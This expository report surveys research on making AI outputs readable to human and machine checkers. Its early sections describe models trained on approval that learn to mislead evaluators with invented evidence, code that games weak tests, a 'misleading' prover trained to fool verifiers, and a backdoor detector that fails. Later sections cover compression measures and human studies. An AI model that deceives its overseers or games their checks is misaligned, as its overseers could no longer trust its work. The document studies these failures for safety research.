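*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how training on human approval affects people's ability to judge a model's work. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and wrote an argument for its choice. Another wrote programs to solve assigned problems. The researchers trained both with rewards that imitated human approval. They then paid people to judge outputs from before and after this training, with a bonus for correct judgments. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each. The ten students who judged programs had ten minutes for each and could run them on their own inputs.

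After the training, people approved of the outputs more often, although the outputs were hardly more accurate. People also accepted many more of the wrong ones.

| Task | What the reward imitated | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | People's verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
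| Programs | Simple tests like those people write | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In terms of the independent-audit argument, the training made bad outputs more likely to look good. Suppose half of all programs are correct and people accept nine in ten of the correct ones. A program they accepted would be correct with probability 0.75 before the training and 0.65 after it.

Before the training, many arguments for wrong answers were easy to recognise as wrong, for instance because they defended one answer and then the other. Afterwards the arguments were more consistent, and their invented or selectively quoted evidence was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students stopped trying to follow them and relied on tests. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that a student wrote,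 while those from the original model typically failed the first. In one case, an evaluator wrongly judged the trained model's program to be correct, although it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's program passed 58.3%, but people could easily find its mistake.

Approval training therefore made these programs less readable. The faulty reward seems to be the cause, because people accepted far fewer wrong outputs when Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead. But the question-answering model's arguments then became unconvincing and left people unsure, because the training didn't reward good explanations. The evaluators also had little time, and would presumably have caught more errors with a whole day for each program.

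### Predicting the reader instead of reporting

Wen and colleagues suggest that their programming model may have learned to predict the tests people would write, since it never saw those tests during training. This resembles a worry in research on *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a system to report what it has worked out. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center published an example in 2021 in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault. People train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" and mark its answers by watching a camera feed. The AI could learn to report what it has worked out about the vault, or to predict what a person watching the feed would say. Both strategies get full marks if the people are always right. But if a thief has fooled the camera in 2 of 100 training cases, reporting gets 98 marks and predicting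 gets 100.

Training an AI to explain theorems could go wrong in the same way. The AI might learn to give whatever reason its readers expect to hear instead of the reason its proof works.

The programming experiment is weak evidence that a model has learned to predict its readers. The reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests in an existing collection. A program that barely passes easy tests in training will probably pass other easy tests too, even if the model predicts nothing about the people who write them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) supports this simpler explanation. It finds that the wrong programs produced by training with weak sets of tests had already appeared among a model's outputs before that training. The training seems to have selected mistakes that the tests missed, rather than teaching the model new ones. This is close to Kumar and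 Garrabrant's outer-loop pressure, which does not require a model of humans.

But models can also learn to adapt to a reader. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trained a model on a faulty reward, with labels indicating how strict its evaluator was. With labels for a strict evaluator, the model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training. It wrongly agreed more often when the labels suggested a lenient evaluator. The results varied a lot, and three of the nine training runs did not produce the improvement. The paper used the model's sensitivity to its evaluator to get better answers, but that sensitivity could also lead a model to do worse work for a careless reader.

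Looking inside a model may not reveal which strategy it has learned. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs on cue, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

### Prover–verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used a machine as the reader. They trained a strong model, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems for a much weaker model, the verifier, which estimates whether a solution is correct. In the main experiment, training the verifier took about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the prover.

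Researchers first trained a prover only to get the right answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate.

They then trained both models in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
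2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly. In the misleading role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier rates highly.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training examples, and both models start the next round from their original state.

Suppose the verifier rates a solution 2 points above the average for that problem. In the helpful role, the prover earns 2 if the solution is correct and −2 if it is wrong. The misleading role reverses the signs. In either role, the prover earns −1 if the solution does not score above the average.

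The misleading solutions expose the verifier's weaknesses, so it can learn to correct them. Over the rounds, the prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and its errors became subtler. In one late example, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and each gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution correctly adds up the areas and rounds up to whole gallons. But it gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and each pay $100 instead of $75.

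Kirchner and colleagues then collected nearly 16,000 verdicts from about 75 people, again with a 45-second limit. People judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, they judged them about as well as the original model's solutions, although the trained prover solved many more problems. In a pilot study of ten people, participants became worse at judging the misleading solutions. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected that result.

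The study measured whether people could spot mistakes under time pressure, which is only part of following a solution. The school problems it used also contain few hard ideas. Still, nobody had trained the prover on these people's verdicts, and Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that the improvement carried over to human readers.

The method worked only when the verifier was weaker than the prover, but not too weak. With a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable. A verifier of equal size did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. If so, the game fails when the prover can predict its reader, which is the same problem as in the vault.

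### The price in accuracy

Kim and Lee report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) that the prover trained in the game reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for the one trained only to be correct. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had made it worse by using the same text for both the prover's working and its explanation.

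Kim and Lee use two models instead. They train a solver only to be correct, and a translator to rewrite each solution for a weak verifier without changing the answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator's versions were right 56.9% of the time. A single prover trained in the ordinary game got 22.3%, though Kim and Lee suggest it might have done better with space for rough work. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to follow. Their method also counts a translation as faithful if it ends with the solver's answer, even if its reasoning is entirely different.

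Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, looked for a similar trade-off in existing models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They showed the opening parts of 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models to two much weaker models and recorded how often the weaker models could then solve the problem. More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked 11th for helpfulness. The most helpful reasoning came from Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was 70% accurate.

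Helpful reasoning was usually long, so a preference for brevity could make reasoning less useful to a weak reader. Roytburg and colleagues also tested *reward models*, which developers train to score outputs as people would. The reward models' scores were almost unrelated to how much the reasoning helped the weaker models, so training on those scores would probably not make reasoning more helpful. The experiments did not include human readers.

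Another way to make reasoning readable is to keep it in one language. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with automatic rewards for answering correctly and following a set format. The model's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed several languages. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward that rose with the share of words in the intended language. In a trial on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent, left mathematics results about the same and made programming results slightly worse, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

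This reward contains almost no information about readers, and a text in one language can still be impossible to follow. DeepSeek also relied on human annotators, who filtered and corrected some of R1-Zero's reasoning for use in the examples that began R1's training (*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, 2025). DeepSeek found that starting from examples designed with human knowledge improved performance (*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, 2026), so making a model more readable need not make it less accurate.

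A strict ban on mixing languages can reduce accuracy more. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, blocked English words while the model QwQ-32B-Preview answered questions in Chinese. The ban lowered the model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems by 5.6 percentage points but raised it on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. Most switches between languages were short, such as the English word "undefined", which is less ambiguous than its Chinese equivalents. A bilingual reader might therefore prefer the mixed version.

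How much readability worsens a model's reasoning also depends on which language the reader needs. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found that models reasoned clearly worse in Korean than in English, and best when they reasoned in English but kept key terms in Korean. According to *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), reasoning worsens most in languages with little training data.

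### A student network and four grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, used a machine student to decide which of AlphaZero's chess concepts were worth teaching to people. To find candidate concepts, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with worse lines it had considered, and looked for simple patterns of internal activity that were stronger throughout the chosen line.

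The student was a version of AlphaZero from partway through its training. For each concept, the researchers chose the latest version that picked the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating it. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. They also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to see whether the concept's own examples helped more. This procedure eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the rest because these did not seem new to people, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

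One surviving concept involves a bishop move that looks pointless. The bishop attacks, Black pushes a pawn to drive it away, and it retreats to the square where a grandmaster would have moved it immediately. But the pawn move has weakened the defence of Black's king, so White can later give up the queen and still come out ahead. If Black's pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose.

Each of the four grandmasters tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without explanation, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Three of them had 12 puzzles in each round, and their scores rose from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7, and from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying the continuations and 47% afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts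 and got worse on two.

These are large gains from few puzzles. However, a solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. No grandmaster studied random positions for comparison, though some of the machine students had. Schut and colleagues concede that the players may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general. But the players cannot simply have memorized AlphaZero's answers, because the test positions were new to them.

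### What a machine reader brings in

Whether using a machine reader avoids relying on a model of human readers depends on the machine's training data. OpenAI's prover and verifier both belonged to the GPT-4 family, which was trained on a large amount of human writing, and both had extra training on mathematics that included proofs by people. People therefore didn't score the solutions, but both models still contained a lot of information about them. This shared training may be why solutions written for the verifier also suited human readers. When Kirchner and colleagues left out the extra mathematics, the prover and verifier training went much the same way, but the models had still learned from ordinary human text.

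AlphaZero and its students had no such background. The researchers used human games to decide where in the network to search and which concepts to discard, but they never gave this information to AlphaZero. The chess study is therefore the best evidence here that a machine reader without a human model can help select things that people can learn.

It may have worked partly because people and chess programs share some concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human concepts in the network, although the network was trained without human games. The overlap may be smaller for more advanced concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) detected human concepts in another chess network with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones. Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's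 late layers, where a machine student may be a poorer guide to what people can learn.

People can also write the verifier by hand. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model learns to convince a fixed verifier of this kind. Such a verifier contains only the information people put into it. But a proof assistant's kernel is also a fixed verifier, and the Riemann proof satisfied several kernels without becoming readable.

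Kim and Lee's division of labour suggests a compromise in which a restricted AI finds the proof and an ordinary language model explains it. The language model would still have a model of humans, however, and could write a persuasive but false explanation.

A reader trained without human text would not remove this risk entirely. Training a system against any fallible reader can teach it what that reader overlooks, and people may overlook some of the same things. A restricted AI trained to satisfy a machine reader could therefore learn to produce errors that people miss, even if it had no information about people. In OpenAI's pilot study, errors that were harder for the verifier to detect were apparently harder for people too. Those models already had information about people, so the study cannot show how much the game contributed.

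## Brevity, modularity and description length as measures of readability

If a program could calculate how readable an answer is, training would not need a human or machine reader. A *stand-in measure* is a quantity, such as length, that a program can compute without consulting people and that developers use in place of readability. For example, the Sudoku program always picked the explanation that cited the fewest cells and rules. With a reliable stand-in measure, a restricted AI could learn to write clear explanations without learning anything about its readers.

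### Shortening proofs by machine

David Hilbert considered adding a 24th problem to his 1900 list, about what makes one proof simpler than another, but he left it out. People who simplify computer proofs usually count steps. In *Proof Simplification and Automated Theorem Proving*, Kinyon (2018) had the program Prover9 prove an algebraic identity, gave it the steps of its own proof as hints and ran it again. Over two rounds, the proof shrank from 470 steps to 236. When he also barred formulas of more than 48 symbols, it shrank to 192. Stricter limits later produced a proof with 195 steps, whose longest formula had 34 symbols instead of 41. Kinyon thinks that which of two such proofs is simpler depends on the context. *A Spectrum of Applications of Automated Reasoning* describes a similar conflict, in which a proof that avoids a deep lemma may be longer but does not require readers to master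 the lemma.

In the Equational Theories Project, the program Vampire took 62 steps to prove that any operation ◇ satisfying x = x ◇ (y ◇ ((z ◇ x) ◇ y)) for all x, y and z also satisfies x = x ◇ (y ◇ (z ◇ (x ◇ z))). The proof was unintelligible, and Terence Tao challenged people to find another by any means. *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)* (Kondylidou, Blanchette and Heule, 2026) presents a tool that takes the intermediate results of such a proof, has two programs prove each one again, and joins the shortest proofs. The tool shortened the 62-step proof to 20 steps, and another from 151 steps to 10. A person can check 20 substitutions by hand but may still not see why one law implies the other.

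*Commutativity theorems for groups and semigroups* (2017) describes how mathematicians tried to get insight from a 167-step machine proof. Changing a setting made the proof 19 steps shorter, but they found the essential idea by looking at special cases of a more general theorem. They then turned that idea into a lemma.

In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to shorten Lean proofs. The model proposed shorter versions, Lean rejected the invalid ones, and the researchers either trained the model on the successful cuts or rewarded it in proportion to their size. They measured length in tokens, roughly the words and symbols of the code, and ignored comments. Repeated shortening reduced the length of machine-generated proofs of competition problems by an average of 87% in one collection and 57% in a harder one.

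One of these problems gives three equations,

3a + b + c = −3, a + 3b + c = 9, a + b + 3c = 19,

and asks for a proof that abc = −56. The original proof has 214 tokens. It derives b = a + 6 and c = a + 11, and from these a = −4, b = 2 and c = 7. The shortened proof has 11 tokens. It states that a = −4 and leaves everything else to Lean commands that search for algebraic proofs automatically. Much of what disappeared was padding, but the two equations that a person would use to solve the problem disappeared too. The shortest script can therefore be the hardest to learn from, because every step it leaves to automation is one that the reader has to reconstruct.

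Counting the steps that the kernel checks, instead of the tokens in the script, has the opposite problem: it includes all the detailed steps that automatic commands generate, which hardly anyone would want to read. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) found that these make up 32% of the steps in a sample of OpenAI's Lean proofs and 9% of those in Mathlib.

Brevity can also conflict with speed. Most of the shortened proofs ran faster, but some ran much slower because Lean had to try cases one by one. When Gu and colleagues minimized computing effort instead, the slow proofs disappeared and the rest became only slightly longer. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026) also targets properties that a program can measure without a reader, namely source length, the computation needed for checking, and compatibility with several versions of Lean.

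Removing padding surely helps readers, but a short result can still fail to explain anything. Alpöge's three-line map for the Jacobian conjecture explained nothing, and the much shorter version of the Riemann proof did not by itself show why the theorem is true.

### Lemmas and learned libraries

People make long arguments manageable by proving a useful claim once, naming it and using it again. *Modularity* is the degree to which an output consists of parts that people can understand, check and reuse separately. A program can estimate it by counting the parts, counting how often each is used, or calculating how much they shorten the whole.

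Aryal gives a rule for the last of these. If an argument of p steps is used u times, naming it makes the proof shorter when

(u − 1) × p > u + 1.

Naming a 20-step argument as a lemma saves 36 steps if a proof uses it three times, but naming an argument of any length saves nothing if the proof uses it only once. In 1984, the logician George Boolos described an inference whose proof takes a few pages with lemmas but would be too long to write down without them, even using the whole physical universe.

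Some programs look for reusable parts themselves, which researchers call *library learning*. *DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system that alternates between "awake" phases, when it writes small programs to solve problems, and "asleep" phases, when it looks for pieces that recur in its solutions and adds them to its library as new routines. While asleep, it also trains a neural network to guess which routines a new problem will need. New routines can build on old ones. For example, DreamCoder learned a routine that finds the nth largest number in a list, which makes a sorting program very short.

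A later system, Stitch, searches for routines more efficiently. *babble* (2022) explains that Stitch starts with a pattern that matches any piece of code and makes it more specific until this no longer helps. The system babble uses known equations to recognize equivalent pieces of code that look different. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (2022) compares Stitch with DreamCoder on five kinds of problem. Stitch compressed the programs at least as well as DreamCoder every time on four of them and usually on the fifth.

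These systems keep a routine because it makes programs shorter, but a person may not be able to say what the routine is for. The systems may not even reuse it. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined TroVE and LEGO-Prover, two systems that build libraries for mathematics, and found that neither directly reused what it had learned.

Counting parts is an even worse measure. In the typical OpenAI project that Aryal examined, proofs contain 1.20 intermediate claims per 100 steps, compared with 0.36 in Mathlib. By this count, the machine proofs are over three times as modular as a library that people have spent years polishing. But many of the claims don't make the proofs shorter, and 40% of OpenAI's proofs would be shorter without any of them, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. The machine proofs also repeat arguments that the models could have named. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73% of the shortening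 available from naming repeated arguments, while OpenAI's achieve 31%. Among proofs that use no automatic commands, the figures are 86% and 55%.

That seems to favour measuring how much space the parts save. However, 74% of the intermediate claims in Mathlib's proofs are also used only once. They make those proofs slightly longer, so a system trained only to save space would delete them, but people presumably include them because they divide an argument into steps with a clear purpose. Aryal's measure also counts only exact repetitions, so it misses the most useful kind of lemma, a general statement that applies to several different cases.

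*Proof-Refactor* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single number measures readability well enough. A system rewarded for brevity can compress its code without making it clearer, and one rewarded for the number of lemmas can add useless ones. Instead, the paper has a language model follow the steps of a human editor. The model picks out meaningful fragments of a proof, designs more general lemmas to replace them, proves the lemmas and rewrites the original proof to use them.

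An AI judge then compared the results with those of an ordinary editing agent. On 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, it scored the new method's proofs 4.26 for readability and the agent's 3.99, although the agent had removed more words (8.3% against 4.5%). On 96 older Putnam problems, the new method's proofs again scored higher, 4.18 against 3.67, but this time the new method had also removed more words. By the judge's scores, then, the proofs with more words removed were more readable only on the older problems. The judge and human reviewers agreed on the better version for 75% of 28 problems, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Because the judge was a language model, the method still depends on a model of human readers.

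### The shortest description

Description length combines brevity and modularity in one number. Suppose someone wants to send data D to a friend. The sender can first describe a general rule or hypothesis H and then whatever the rule leaves open. The total cost in bits is

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the length of the rule and L(D | H) is the length of the data for someone who already has the rule. The best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total.

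For example, suppose D labels each whole number from 1 to 1,023 "yes" or "no". Sending the labels one by one takes 1,023 bits. If the labels change from no to yes at a threshold, there are 1,024 possible thresholds, so naming the right one takes 10 bits. If three numbers break the rule, naming each of them takes another 10 bits, for about 40 in total. A more complicated rule that covers the exceptions is worth having only if it adds fewer bits than the 30 it saves.

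*Kolmogorov complexity* extends the idea to any text. For a computer U, the complexity of a text x is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

K_U(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }.

K_U(x), the length of the shortest program that prints the text x on computer U, depends on the choice of computer, but only up to a constant. For any two general-purpose computers U and V, K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most a number c that is the same for every x, because a translator of fixed length lets one computer run the other's programs. The constant hardly matters for very long texts, but it can matter a great deal for an explanation, which may be shorter than the translator. For example, on a computer with the Riemann proof built in, a one-bit program could print the whole proof.

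Kolmogorov complexity is a poor guide to whether a proof is readable, and no algorithm can compute it for every text. A program can go through all possible texts in order of length and print the first one that Lean's kernel accepts as a proof of a given theorem. This program is hardly longer than the statement of the theorem, so every theorem with a formal proof has a proof with a very short description. A reader learns nothing from that description about why the theorem holds, and running the program would usually take far too long to be practical.

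Charles Bennett's *logical depth*, which he defined in 1988, measures that time. It is the shortest running time of any program that prints x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest one:

depth_s(x) = min { running time of p : U(p) = x and length of p ≤ K_U(x) + s }.

A few lines of code specify all the digits of π, but computing many of them takes a long time. Emma Haruka Iwao of Google needed 121 days to compute 31.4 trillion digits in 2019. The depth of π is still modest, since fast methods exist and the computation takes long mainly because there are so many digits. Random digits are not deep in this sense, because the shortest program for them contains them and prints them. Depth indicates how much calculation a text saves its reader from repeating. A table of the digits of π saves a lot of work but explains nothing, so depth cannot replace readability either.

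### Lengths that depend on the reader

Description length comes closer to measuring readability if the computer that decodes the description already contains what the reader knows. Someone who knows about factorials can remember 5,040 as 7! instead of as four digits. Similarly, a proof that cites a well-known theorem is short for readers who know the theorem but very long for anyone who has to learn it first.

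In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue that human mathematics differs from the set of all valid deductions because people can compress it with definitions built on other definitions. Decimal notation is a simple example, since it writes a million with seven digits instead of a million tally marks. In Mathlib, they found that the text of an entry stays about the same length regardless of how many layers of definitions it uses, but its length when written out in basic symbols grows exponentially with the number of layers.

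*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) proposes that AI systems exploring mathematics should look for compressible areas, because results there are most likely to be fruitful and explicable. A restricted AI could follow this advice without any information about people. But a statement can be short because it uses layers of definitions that a machine has invented, and mathematicians who have never seen those definitions will not be able to read it. Someone therefore has to decide which definitions count as known, and the answer depends on the readers.

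Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, apply the two-part formula to software. Their system rewrites several programs to share a library, and chooses the version with the smallest value of

L(library) + the sum of L(program | library) over all the programs.

They take each length to be −log p, where p is the probability that a language model gives to the code, so predictable code counts as short. They cite Perl golf, a game of writing the shortest possible Perl program, to show that a program with the fewest symbols can be incomprehensible. On sets of competition programs, the system reduced description length by 47%, although 38% of its library functions were used only once.

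Four of the researchers compared 19 pairs of rewritten programs without knowing the scores. Their preferences agreed best with description length, and reasonably well with the number of tokens. But they had instructions to put reusability first, and nobody tested how well they understood the code. The language model also stood in for a human reader, and like OpenAI's verifier, it had learned from human writing.

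Aryal used a much simpler model, which predicts each token from the previous four and was trained only on Mathlib. OpenAI's proofs averaged 7.00 bits per token under this model, compared with 5.15 for parts of Mathlib left out of its training. About 76% of the gap came from the names of lemmas, assumptions and definitions, so changing these names would remove much of it without changing the reasoning. The model measures how closely a text follows Mathlib's habits. It contains information about how people write formal mathematics but not about what persuades them, so it would be fairly safe to give to a restricted AI, though it is a rather superficial measure.

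### When a shorter explanation is a better one

There is still a good case for connecting compression with understanding. In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld proposes that one person understands something better than another if she can work out more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. By this standard, the program that searches all possible proofs gives nobody any understanding, because no person could get useful information from it. Tao's account of the Jacobian map does well, because it replaces 1,329 equations with a single reason that also predicts how the map behaves elsewhere.

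Research on neural networks provides a more exact test. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small networks to pick the largest of several numbers and then proved that the networks are usually right. The simplest proof runs a network on every possible input, which for four numbers from 0 to 63 means 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, cases. At the other extreme, a proof that the network is right at least 0% of the time needs no computation but gives no information about its accuracy.

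Between these extremes, researchers can use their understanding of the network's internal workings to skip most of the cases. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes turning an explanation into a program that proves a minimum level of accuracy. An accurate, simple explanation gives a short proof and a minimum close to the true accuracy. If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the program has to use the worst case for whatever is missing, which lowers the minimum. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding made the proofs shorter.

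Their networks had a single layer and performed a toy task, and the proofs did not lead to any really new insights. They also found that small errors with no pattern add up and weaken the guarantee. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work, doubts that such guarantees will ever be practical for large networks, because a proof has to rule out every accidental interaction between a network's parts. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes instead assuming that there is no hidden structure until someone points it out.

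ARC measures the quality of such an explanation by

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

This is close to the two-part formula for description length. ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, that always outputs TRUE. The inputs have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations. Without an explanation, each TRUE output is as surprising as a fair coin landing heads, which is 1 bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

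| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| The AND and OR gates follow a pattern too | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing that the last gate is an OR makes each TRUE much less surprising. Noticing the NOT gates hardly helps by itself. But together with the AND and OR gates, they show that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other. For any input, one half must therefore output TRUE, so the final OR gate does too.

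The explanation with the best score is also the one a person would find most satisfying. However, the 23 bits do not include the logical rule that connects the patterns to the conclusion, which is that "not (a and b)" means the same as "(not a) or (not b)". Someone who did not know this rule could verify every pattern in the table and still not understand why the output is always TRUE.

### Measures compared with human performance

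Programmers have long used formulas to judge how hard code is to follow. Simone Scalabrino and colleagues tested 121 measures, including the number of lines, the number of paths through the code and existing readability formulas. They compared these measures with 444 evaluations from 63 developers, who read short pieces of Java code, said whether they understood them and answered questions about them. No single measure captured how well the developers understood the code. Combining several measures improved the predictions, but not enough to make them useful in practice.

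Controlled experiments have found clearer effects, mostly on speed. Isaac Lage and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of rules and asked them to work out what the rules implied, check a suggested answer, or say whether a change in the facts would alter it. More complicated rules mainly made people slower and less satisfied. Newly defined concepts slowed them down more than repeated terms did. This suggests that modularity can make proofs harder to read, because readers have to learn each new lemma or definition. A new lemma can help someone who uses it many times but still burden someone who reads a single proof.

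Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of a model's size in experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants saw New York apartment prices estimated by a formula that used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and some could also see how the formula weighted those facts. Those who saw the weights in the two-fact formula were best at predicting its estimates. But participants who could see a formula's weights were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information. Being able to predict the small model therefore did not make people better at catching its errors, which an audit requires.

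The AI researcher Donald Michie thought that whether people can understand a program depends on how much calculation it requires as well as on its size. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes his *human window* as the class of programs with a balance of storage and calculation that suits human understanding. A chess endgame can be represented in two ways that fall outside this window. With a king and queen against a king and rook, there are at most 64⁴ ways to place the pieces, and a computer can store the best move for each legal position. A player who memorized this table would never need to calculate, but nobody can memorize millions of positions. The rules of chess determine the same moves and fit on about a page, but a player would have to search dozens of moves ahead to find them.

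Ken Thompson of Bell Labs built such a table in the 1970s, and the grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win against it with the queen. Perfect play would have won from his starting position in 31 moves, but Browne could not win within the 50 the rules allowed. After studying the endgame, he tried again from another position of the same difficulty and won on the 50th move. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) recounts that early programs compressed endgame data into decision trees, which are sequences of questions about a position, but chess experts found the trees too complex to understand.

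Ai and colleagues turned the human window into a testable prediction. They predicted that an explanation would do harm if it contained more rules than people could learn, and would not help if applying it took as much mental work as solving the problem without it. They estimated this work by counting the symbols a person would have to handle at each step.

The participants played a disguised version of noughts and crosses, in which they captured territories on islands. A program had learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The rule for winning in two moves is to create two threats at once while leaving the opponent with none. All the participants practised on nine positions and saw the correct answers, and half also saw explanations based on the program's rules. The main comparison was between two groups of 29 people, recruited online, whose initial scores were neither very high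 nor very low.

| Moves needed to win | Rules in the explanation | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | No clear benefit |
| Two | 2 | Better results than practice alone (p = 0.028) |
| Three | 7 | Worse results than before the explanation (p = 0.005) |

(The value p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanation had no effect.)

Ranking the explanations by length alone would have given the wrong order of usefulness. The explanation of one-move wins was the shortest and did not help, presumably because people can see such a win for themselves. The explanation of three-move wins was correct and still short by most standards, but it left people worse at the game, so an accurate explanation can be worse than no explanation.

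The evidence for the window is still thin. In three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, explanations had no consistent effect, perhaps because many players already knew the game. Ai and colleagues also estimated the limit on rules from what participants in the same study managed to put into words, so the study did not test that limit independently. The estimate was about two rules for people recruited online and four for a small group of students, so someone has to test the intended readers to find the right limit. They could then give it to a restricted AI as a single number.

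## Whether formalization projects increased human understanding

People who formalize a proof have to work through it in far more detail than any reader would, so they very likely learn something from it. But a formalization can succeed without explaining anything new, as Gonthier's formalization of the four-colour theorem did.

A project has increased understanding if, by the end, people have at least one of these things that they lacked before:

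1. a simpler proof;
2. the knowledge that some assumption or ingredient is unnecessary;
3. a correction to an error;
4. a clearer division of the proof into parts;
5. more people who can explain the result.

The last of these is closest to understanding. A corrected error is weaker evidence of it, because people can fix a slip without learning why the theorem is true.

### Scholze's doubt

In December 2020, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze challenged users of Lean to formalize a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved. In *Liquid tensor experiment*, he wrote that the theorem might be his most important so far, and that he still had "some small lingering doubts" about it.

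The theorem belongs to condensed mathematics, in which Clausen and Scholze replace topological spaces, the usual setting for studying continuity, with objects built from a kind of infinitely fine dust. The interval from 0 to 1 is a simple example. Every number in it has a decimal expansion, and the infinite strings of digits form a dust in which no two strings are connected. Gluing together strings that stand for the same number, such as 0.0999… and 0.1000…, produces the interval. The theorem says that

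Ext^i(M, V) = 0 for i = 1, 2, 3, …

where M is a certain space of measures and V is a space of vectors with a notion of length. For i = 1, this means that M and V fit together into a larger object only in the obvious way. If it were false, condensed mathematics could probably not handle real functional analysis, the study of spaces of functions.

Scholze had good reasons to worry about his proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021), he had worked it out in his head during one week in July 2019 and finished it with a hangover. Study groups around the world had studied condensed mathematics but stopped before this proof. He also knew he could be persuasive when he was wrong. He had twice received full marks for an incorrect solution in selection exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he had once convinced some top mathematicians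 with a fatally flawed proof. Other people would use the theorem without reading its proof, so a mistake might never be noticed.

### How the work was divided

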